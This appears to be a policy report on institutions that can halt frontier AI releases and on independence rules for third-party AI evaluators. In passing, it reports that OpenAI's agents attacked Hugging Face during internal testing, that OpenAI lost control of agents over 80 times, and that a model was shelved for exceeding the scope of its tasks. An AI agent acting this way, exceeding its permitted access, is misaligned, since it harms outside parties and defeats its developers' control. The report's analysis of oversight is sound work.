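The Committee's authority became part of a legal agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change and set conditions for not doing so. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the Committee under OpenAI's nonprofit and gives the Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Committee can halt a release even if the model scores below OpenAI's own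 risk thresholds, such as the one for help with biological weapons.

On safety questions, the memorandum requires the Committee and the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information it gets.

It is less clear who would act if the company released a model against the Committee's orders. The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but most of its members are also company directors, so they would largely be acting against themselves. California's attorney general could also go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under the memorandum, and this seems the more credible threat. But the nonprofit's board could legally weaken the Committee first, because the memorandum requires it only to notify the attorney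 general before any material change to the Committee's authority.

The nonprofit also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. It received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion. The directors must ignore that loss when they decide on safety, but even a director who doesn't care about profit might find that hard, because the nonprofit could have spent the money on medical research.

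Some directors have business ties as well. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by Encode and a group of legal advocates, pointed out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Neither appears to sit on the Committee, but both help choose its members.

In September 2026 the nonprofit's board added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Committee. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, advises the US government, and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment seems to satisfy a condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that at least two nonprofit directors stay off the company's board.

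In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A management that only wanted approval would probably not have chosen someone with these views. But he didn't say whether he had kept any OpenAI shares from his earlier job, which an informed observer would want to know.

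### Has the Committee ever stopped anything?

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter wouldn't say whether the Committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

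Kolter was more open under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that the Committee had formally requested delays to models twice. It had also caused delays "many other times" by asking for more data before its final review, and nobody at the company had resisted. This is good evidence that the Committee has real power. But Kolter did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or only waited a few days for missing documents.

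The Committee's part in the biggest safety decisions of 2026 is even less clear. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face and after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. It later shelved the release of the next Astra model, GPT-6.1, because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro. Press accounts present these as the company's decisions and don't mention an order from the Committee. The Committee may have pushed for them in private, or management may have acted before the Committee needed to.

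OpenAI said the Committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Committee knew about the warning signs beforehand, which matters because a committee of part-time directors can veto only what it is told about. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

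The attack also happened during internal testing, long before any release. The Committee's mandate covers "model development and deployment", so it could presumably have stopped the tests. However, OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the Committee its approval right or explained what counts as a decision about "safety and security".

Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the Committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later, the review he co-signed found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This division of labour is odd if the nonprofit is meant to check the company's safety decisions. Without such staff, the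 embedded assessors' right to approach the Committee directly matters more, because they could tell it things that management hadn't.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people without a financial stake some control over the company. The Trust owns a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board.

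The Trust elected the software executive Jay Kreps to Anthropic's board in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said that directors chosen by the Trust then made up a majority. On paper, a board majority can replace the chief executive.

The Trust's power is slow and indirect. The trustees can't veto a release, order a test or pause a training run. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would still have to agree. This could take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The three directors named above are business leaders, not specialists in AI safety, so they would probably rely on Anthropic's staff or an outside evaluator to explain the risk.

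Anthropic picked the first trustees, including Christiano, who left in 2024. Sitting trustees now elect new ones, so management can't simply dismiss a trustee who causes trouble. Under the original design, though, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's executives and investors have defended this as a failsafe in case the arrangement goes badly wrong, which is reasonable for an untested structure. But it also means that the trustees could lose their power if enough shareholders object to how they use it.

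If that limit survived Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, it may matter more now. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed a release and would put off the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. He presented the delays as the company's own decision. There is no public sign that the Trust asked for them or has ever removed a director.

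### Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI's well-being council

Meta's Oversight Board is probably the best-known case of a technology company giving outsiders binding power over its decisions, though it doesn't evaluate frontier models. Since 2020 it has reviewed Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's charter for the Board requires the company to carry out each ruling unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta only has to consider these and respond.

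In its most famous case, the Board ruled in May 2021 on Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump's account after the attack on the US Capitol that January. It upheld the suspension, but objected that Facebook's rules didn't provide for indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook changed the suspension to two years. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful content and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily, but it couldn't reverse the changes, which affected far more posts than it could review one by one.

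Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. The trustees can remove a Board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they voted. These protections are better than any that OpenAI's embedded assessors have. However, Meta helped choose the first members, and it decides whether to add more money when the trust runs low.

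An AI developer could copy this model and let a board with its own funds make binding rulings on individual releases. The developer would probably still want to write the general rules, and could then loosen any danger threshold it thought the board had applied too strictly.

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has no binding power. OpenAI announced the council in October 2025 to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people. The company chose the eight members, mostly researchers in psychology, child development and digital health, and said it remained responsible for its own decisions.

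In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that council members had warned OpenAI against its plan to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had delayed the feature but still meant to introduce it. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Employees and investors had also been uneasy, so we can't tell how much the council's advice mattered. If OpenAI had gone ahead, the members could only have complained or resigned.

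### The European Commission

The European Commission's power comes from legislation, so a developer can't withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Either way, the evaluation can include access to the model and its source code. The experts must meet the same independence standard as members of the EU's scientific panel.

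If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access for an evaluation.

Developers have no say in who runs the Commission. National governments nominate its members and the European Parliament approves them, and the EU's treaties forbid them to do other paid work. But the Commission wants AI companies to invest in Europe, and the American government dislikes EU rules on American technology companies. Either pressure could make the Commission cautious about withdrawing a popular model, though neither gives a particular developer the power over it that OpenAI's directors have over their Committee.

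The Commission's powers mainly cover models on the EU market. It is much less clear what it could do about a model that a developer uses only internally in California, as OpenAI did with the models that attacked Hugging Face. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a frontier model, so its willingness to use these powers is untested. Any developer it did punish could appeal to the EU's courts.

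### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

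The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can't bind OpenAI without a court order. He is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The court had not ruled on these claims by early December.

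Bonta sued both OpenAI's business and the nonprofit that supervises it. A year earlier, he had agreed to the restructuring partly because the nonprofit's Committee would oversee safety. The complaint also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", almost certainly from Christiano's statement. A Committee member's candour is now evidence against the organisation he helps to oversee. Lawyers might therefore advise future members to say less, which would leave the public knowing even less about the Committee.

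California's voters elect the attorney general, so he doesn't owe his job to OpenAI, which he is suing. But the state benefits a lot from the AI industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That gives him a reason to be lenient, though an elected official may also gain from a popular lawsuit. A judge who shares neither interest decides the case, which is a strong safeguard. The main drawback is that a court may need years to decide a case about models that OpenAI will have replaced within months.

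No federal agency seems to have a clear power to halt a frontier model for safety reasons. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to create one, along with mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build its successor. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, noted that his first appeal in September had led to "no new laws, no real enforcement". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford compliance more easily than small ones. His worry about small companies is fair, though Congress could apply the rules only to models above a certain size.

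### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The developers' own plan is a body they would run together. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led organisation that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them from the business. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

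Reports conflict on whether the government would supervise this body, mainly because the plan changed. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to reach an industry consensus before it got involved. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* and Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* report that by late September the companies intended to go ahead alone. Some company representatives still hoped for a link to the government later.

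The Authority still appears to be only a plan in early December 2026. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, but nobody seems to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules. A White House statement from December concerns promises made under September's voluntary accord, which don't create the Authority. Six companies, including these three, promised to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

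If it launches, the Authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and spell out how the labs' voluntary commitments should work, Asianet Newsable reported. Its planners disagreed about whether it should also test models itself. Some thought the government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too few resources to test models thoroughly.

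The Authority would also set the qualifications for independent auditors of AI models. This could be its most important power, because it would give three developers indirect control over who may audit them. They could use that control to keep out incompetent auditors, or to demand qualifications that only friendly firms have. The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Christiano and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Both have the right expertise, but Barnes would be advising on standards for her own organisation and its competitors.

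FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms, is a poor precedent for letting a private body stop an AI developer's releases without government oversight. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. FINRA's governors from outside the industry also outnumber those from within it. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

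### When competitors judge each other

American courts have long been wary of boards whose members regulate their own competitors. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Alabama Board of Optometry tried to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a chain of opticians. Only optometrists in independent practice could sit on the board, although nearly half of the state's optometrists worked for someone else. Board members might gain customers if those optometrists lost their licences. The US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that this financial interest disqualified the board from deciding the case, even without proof that any member had acted out of greed.

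The Court was more lenient about who writes rules than about who judges violations. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), it let Texas reserve most seats on its optometry board for members of a professional association that opposed commercial chains. An optometrist from a chain had no right to a sympathetic regulator, but he had a right to a fair hearing if the board tried to discipline him. On this reasoning, a court would be more likely to let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write safety standards than judge whether xAI had broken them.

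Both cases rest on constitutional rights that bind only the government, so they wouldn't apply to a purely private Standards Authority. They could matter, though, if a law required the Authority's approval before a release. A rival whose model the Authority rejected could then argue, as the Alabama optometrists did, that the people judging it would profit from its failure.

Antitrust law, which protects competition, applies to private companies, but state bodies can be immune. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) began when people who weren't dentists offered cheap teeth whitening. The state's dental board, controlled by practising dentists, sent them at least 47 letters ordering them to stop, and many did. The board argued that it was immune because it was part of the state. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling six to three that a board controlled by active competitors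 gets the state's immunity only if the state actively supervises it. An official with no stake in the market must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto them.

A private Standards Authority would have no such immunity. It would probably face little legal risk if it only published testing methods that anyone could use, but much more if the three companies agreed through it to delay their models, or used it to keep a smaller competitor out of the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit (the pipes that protect wiring) had packed a meeting of a private standards association with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. They won the vote by 394 to 390, but the Supreme Court ruled that the largest of them was not immune from an antitrust suit.

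Safety isn't an automatic defence either. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when a society of engineers claimed that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Developers that sincerely wanted to slow down together would therefore have good reason to seek an exemption from Congress. Congress could demand public supervision in return, which would make the Authority more powerful and more independent of its founders.

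The table rates each body's power over a developer and its independence from that developer. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Body | Power | Independence | Who appoints and removes members | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | High: can halt a release | Low to moderate | The nonprofit's board, most of whom are also company directors | Two formal requests for delay |
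| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Moderate: elects directors but can't stop a model itself | Moderate | Sitting trustees, though shareholders could change the Trust | Has elected several directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | High over single posts, low over policy | Moderate to high | Trustees, who can't remove members for their rulings | Many binding rulings, including one on Trump's account |
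| OpenAI's well-being council | None: only advises | Low to moderate | OpenAI | Warned against a feature that OpenAI later shelved |
| European Commission | High: can fine developers and withdraw models from the EU market | High | National governments and the European Parliament | No fine or withdrawal apparent by December 2026 |
| California's attorney general and courts | High, but only if a judge agrees | High | Voters elect the attorney general; judges are separate from him | Suit against OpenAI, undecided |
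| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Low, unless a public body supervises it | Apparently the founding companies at first | None |

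## What do current standards and laws require of an independent evaluator?

Regulators that can order a model off the market and boards that can delay a release may rely on outside evaluators that call themselves independent. Evaluation organisations have written a standard for this independence, several American states have passed laws on AI auditors, and the EU has a code of practice for developers. These texts mostly require evaluators to disclose their ties, forbidding only a few, and usually let the developer choose the evaluator.

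### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the Forum, and SecureBio, a Forum member, helped develop the standard. Under AEF-1, which also covers conflicts of interest, evaluators should have enough access and time, control their own analysis and explain their methods.

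The strictest condition on ties is that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the company whose model is being evaluated. If OpenAI owned an evaluation firm, that firm's evaluations of OpenAI models couldn't meet the condition. An ordinary fee probably wouldn't break it, at least if the evaluator could survive without the fee.

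For most ties short of control, disclosure is enough. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including any shares that the developer or a competitor holds in the evaluator, and any staff who work for either company at the time of the evaluation. But AEF-1 seems to expect staff to step back if they, their spouse or their dependants own shares directly.

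Evaluators fill out a checklist of questions based on these conditions and publish their answers with their reports. No outside body appears to check the answers. A journalist or former employee might later expose a false answer, but an answer that is literally true but unhelpful would not break any rule.

The disclosures can still be useful when an evaluation falls short. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to assess its Astra model before release, and that SecureBio ended up with four. The standard gave SecureBio no way to make OpenAI wait, so it narrowed its assessment and disclosed all of this. Because readers know that SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended minimum, they can treat a reassuring result with caution.

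SecureBio has published its own principles, which expand on AEF-1. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and assesses others without payment, and it discloses in every public report whether the company paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication to point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

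These are good rules, but SecureBio currently works for Anthropic under terms that require Anthropic's approval to publish. The terms don't necessarily breach the principles, which promise an independent report only where public disclosure is "appropriate". But an evaluator can adopt a strong policy and then sign a contract that gives it less freedom than the policy suggests. Readers would need to see both the policy and the contract to know how independent a particular assessment was.

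### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that Geoffrey Hinton and others signed in September, sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. It bans ownership and governance ties to "frontier AI companies" in general, so it would also prevent an evaluator owned by OpenAI from evaluating Anthropic.

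The letter rules out payments that depend on the findings, but a flat fee would still be acceptable. For example, an evaluator could charge Google $2 million for a report, as long as Google owed that amount whatever the report found.

Some of the letter's terms would need definitions before anyone could enforce them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire but probably doesn't "own" it, since investors in an early funding round usually buy only a minority of the shares. The word "significant" is also ambiguous in the ban on "other significant commercial business." A $500,000 consulting contract hardly matters to Accenture, which takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, but it could keep a small nonprofit open.

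The other conditions concern how developers treat evaluators. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and give them as much access as highly privileged employees have. Evaluators should be able to talk to staff one-on-one and go directly to the developer's board. The developer could redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect things like security, privacy and intellectual property.

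The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbour. The signatories want evaluators to be confident of continued funding even if their conclusions are unflattering, but don't specify who would provide it.

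OpenAI's pilot, announced two months later, meets some of these conditions, such as using several organisations, but falls short on access to staff and on publication. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, had signed the letter in a personal capacity. Refusing OpenAI's terms might have meant getting no access. That is a decent reason to compromise, but it shows that even the letter's supporters can't treat its conditions as a minimum while developers control access.

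### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. In November 2026 he criticised the ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry, and people involved in the project responded by pointing him to the standard. He reviewed the standard in a second post on 3 December. The Forum doesn't appear to have published a formal reply to that post.

Bak-Coleman starts with the checklist's question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Evaluators could truthfully answer no if they left the developer last month, just finished a consulting contract there, or are considering a job offer from it. He contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Under a similar rule, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 would have had to list any contributor's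 job at OpenAI since May 2022.

He is right about the question, but AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could easily cover a recent job or a pending offer. METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic despite answering "No" on the checklist. But evaluators decide for themselves which past jobs are relevant, and a reader who sees "No" on the checklist may not look any further. A look-back period would remove most of that discretion. The field would lose little expertise, because a rule like the one at PNAS only requires authors to declare an old job.

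Bak-Coleman's second complaint, that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor, is also correct. The condition on control covers only the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching that condition. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held, so readers would probably learn about the tie, but they would have to judge for themselves how much it mattered. The Forum's September letter closes this gap for embedded evaluators by excluding organisations that any frontier company owns or governs.

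Medicine has a stricter rule for competitors. As Bak-Coleman points out, two American heart associations treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one that the guideline panel is discussing. The member can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Evaluation teams seldom vote, so the closest equivalent would be to let the person explain technical points but not help write the conclusions.

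On family ties, AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, an unmarried partner in a similar position, or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an organisation that evaluates the company. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

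The example is deliberately absurd, and an evaluator who disclosed none of this would clearly breach the general duty. Ordinary ties are harder to judge, such as a close friend on the developer's safety team or a former colleague whose bonus depends on the model's release. METR's disclosures show that evaluators can report such ties without being asked. But an organisation that would rather not mention a friendship could convince itself that the friendship wasn't relevant.

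Donors' undisclosed stakes, which Bak-Coleman also criticises, are a bigger gap. The condition on control doesn't cover a donor who has shares in a developer but isn't acting for it. The general duty of disclosure might cover such a donor, but only if the evaluator knows what the donor owns, and wealthy people rarely publish their private investments. An evaluator could therefore fill in the checklist honestly without revealing its largest donor's stake in the developer.

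Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with a developer's power over an evaluator's future access. This seems to be his hardest objection to answer, because better disclosure would barely help. Almost every evaluator hopes developers will invite it back, so a checklist item disclosing this would look the same in almost every report.

Some of his other complaints are weaker. He compares AEF-1's roughly 19 pages with medical journal editors' conflict-of-interest policy, which takes about a page, but that policy doesn't have to cover access to models or time for testing. His complaint about the references is stronger, since they are nearly all about AI, although medical researchers have dealt with many of the same conflicts for decades. He also claims that the standard makes captured evaluations look independent. The gaps he found show that a captured evaluator could pass the checklist,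 but they don't show that any of the evaluators he names is captured.

### State laws in the United States

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and compares the American laws and bills. It recommends the broad use of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they could benefit if this recommendation were adopted.

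Illinois has the firmest requirement. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo "annual independent third-party audits conducted by qualified professionals", in the words of Kalkar and colleagues. The audits cover the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk and start in 2028. No law in effect in the autumn of 2026 required third-party evaluations, as NPR reported at the time, although Illinois had already passed its requirement.

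The developer must undergo the audit, so it will presumably choose and pay its auditor, much as companies hire the accountants who check their books. That makes the meaning of "independent" important. The word would clearly exclude a developer's own employee. It is less clear whether it excludes a firm that earns a tenth of its income from the developer, or an auditor who left the developer's staff a year ago, and Illinois officials or courts may have to decide.

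Annual audits are also poorly suited to the pace of AI development. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version the evaluator examined, and that a new version needs a new review. A developer that releases four models a year could pass its audit in January and then release models for the rest of the year that no auditor has examined. An audit of the developer's general methods for assessing risk would go out of date more slowly, but it would reveal less about any particular model.

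Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an IVO. It has to demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. A public body therefore checks the claim of independence, which nobody does under AEF-1. However, developers don't have to use a designated organisation, or get an IVO evaluation at all. Those that do get one would presumably choose the organisation and pay for the work.

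A Californian designation will add little to AEF-1 if the agency accepts an evaluator's signed declaration as proof of independence. If the agency examines accounts, donors and recent employment, hospitals and other buyers could rely on the designation without investigating each evaluator themselves. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The register should at least make it easier to find out who is auditing AI systems and to notice when the same people keep doing the audits.

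Connecticut gives the government more control over selection. A law passed in May 2026 created a pilot in which the state can choose up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against standards it sets. A developer therefore can't use an evaluator that the state hasn't approved, though it might still be able to choose the most sympathetic of those approved. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful.

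Lawmakers in Ohio introduced a bill in December 2025 that would offer a voluntary licence to organisations that demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. This requirement is broader than independence from the company under evaluation, because it would also cover ties to that company's competitors. Depending on how Ohio interpreted it, it might exclude nonprofits whose main donors made their money from AI.

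### The FRONTIER AI Act and the White House Accord

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would carry out the assessments and verify that developers were reducing catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026.

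If evaluators needed a licence, the government could revoke the licence of one that hid a conflict of interest. The evaluator would then lose all its mandatory work, not just one client. But the department has an interest of its own, because it also promotes American exports and AI is one of the country's most valuable industries.

Even with licensing, a developer that chose and paid its own assessor could favour the licensed organisation with the mildest reports. Something similar happened with American credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They were officially recognised, but the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid them, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. Congress could avoid this if the bill let the department assign an assessor to each developer.

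Another federal proposal, a discussion draft published in June 2026, would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. Its staff would probably judge an evaluator's methods better than general officials would. According to Kalkar and colleagues, many of the American bills acknowledge that there are no settled standards or authorities for assessing AI tools or IVOs, and rely instead on existing federal, state and international guidance. The people who write that guidance may therefore decide what independence means in practice.

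The White House Accord of September 2026 is much looser. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, so a company that broke it would mainly risk bad publicity and angering the White House.

The phrase doesn't define independence, rule out using the company's business partner, or specify who pays and whether the public will see the results. "Auditor or evaluator" could cover an accounting firm that checks whether a company followed its own procedures, or a research group that tries to make a model misbehave. A company with a dangerous model could pass the first kind of check if its procedures were weak and it followed them carefully.

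The six companies have until the end of December 2026 to hire their auditors, long before any of the new laws could guide the choice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also help decide who counts as qualified, through their planned Standards Authority.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The voluntary Code of Practice for these models goes further, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

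Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as another model that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. It then has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

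The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but a developer could make it easier to invoke by offering unattractive terms. If it gave evaluators five days and insisted on approving their reports, the best organisations might decline, and the developer could then say that nobody suitable was available.

The Code is more detailed about competence than about independence. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience evaluating models and secure ways to handle information. Independence seems to mean, roughly, that the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and that the developer doesn't control its conclusions. Dependence is a matter of degree. An evaluator with a $10 million budget probably doesn't depend on OpenAI if OpenAI pays it $300,000, but almost certainly does if the payment is $6 million. One of the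 evaluator's employees hoping for a job at OpenAI could be a problem in either case, and a rule about the evaluator's finances wouldn't cover this.

The developer chooses the evaluator and would normally pay any fee, but it has to account for the evaluation to the AI Office. It must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model, which should document external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Officials can therefore ask why a developer chose a particular evaluator or used none. The public may find it harder to ask, because the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) preserves commercial confidentiality, and the AI Act's secrecy rules apply to what developers send to the Office.

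Signatories also promise free access for some independent evaluators after release, and agree not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow basic rules, such as responsible disclosure of security flaws. These promises are close to what the Forum's letter calls for. They should help critics whom a developer would never invite to test a model before release, though these critics could study the model only after people had started using it.

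The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The report is not binding, but the Office could draw on it when judging whether a developer chose a suitable evaluator.

### Which ties the texts cover

The table compares how the texts treat five ties between an evaluator and a developer. "Open" means the answer depends on how officials, courts or the companies interpret a general requirement for independence.

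| Text | Employment | Equity | Fees | Nomination by the developer | Future work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Disclose simultaneous jobs | Disclose companies' stakes; staff with direct shares apparently step back | Disclose; no financial control by the developer | No limit | No specific question |
| Forum's letter | Disclose and mitigate | No ownership by frontier companies | Allowed unless they depend on findings; no other significant business | Allowed, but developers should use several evaluators | Funding should survive unflattering findings |
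| Illinois SB 315 | Open | Open | Developer presumably pays | Apparently allowed | Open |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Open | Open | Open | Apparently allowed | Open |
| Connecticut pilot | Open | Open | Open | State selects up to five organisations | Open |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Open | Open | Open | Apparently limited to licensed organisations | Open |
| EU Code of Practice | Open | Open | Apparently allowed short of dependence | Allowed, but the AI Office can question the choice | Open |
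| White House Accord | Open | Open | Open | Apparently allowed | Open |

Many of the open entries could become firm rules. California's agency could refuse to designate an organisation whose staff own shares in developers, and the Department of Commerce could attach a similar condition to its licences. Employment, equity and fees are fairly easy to regulate because they leave records that an official can ask for, such as contracts, lists of shareholders and accounts.

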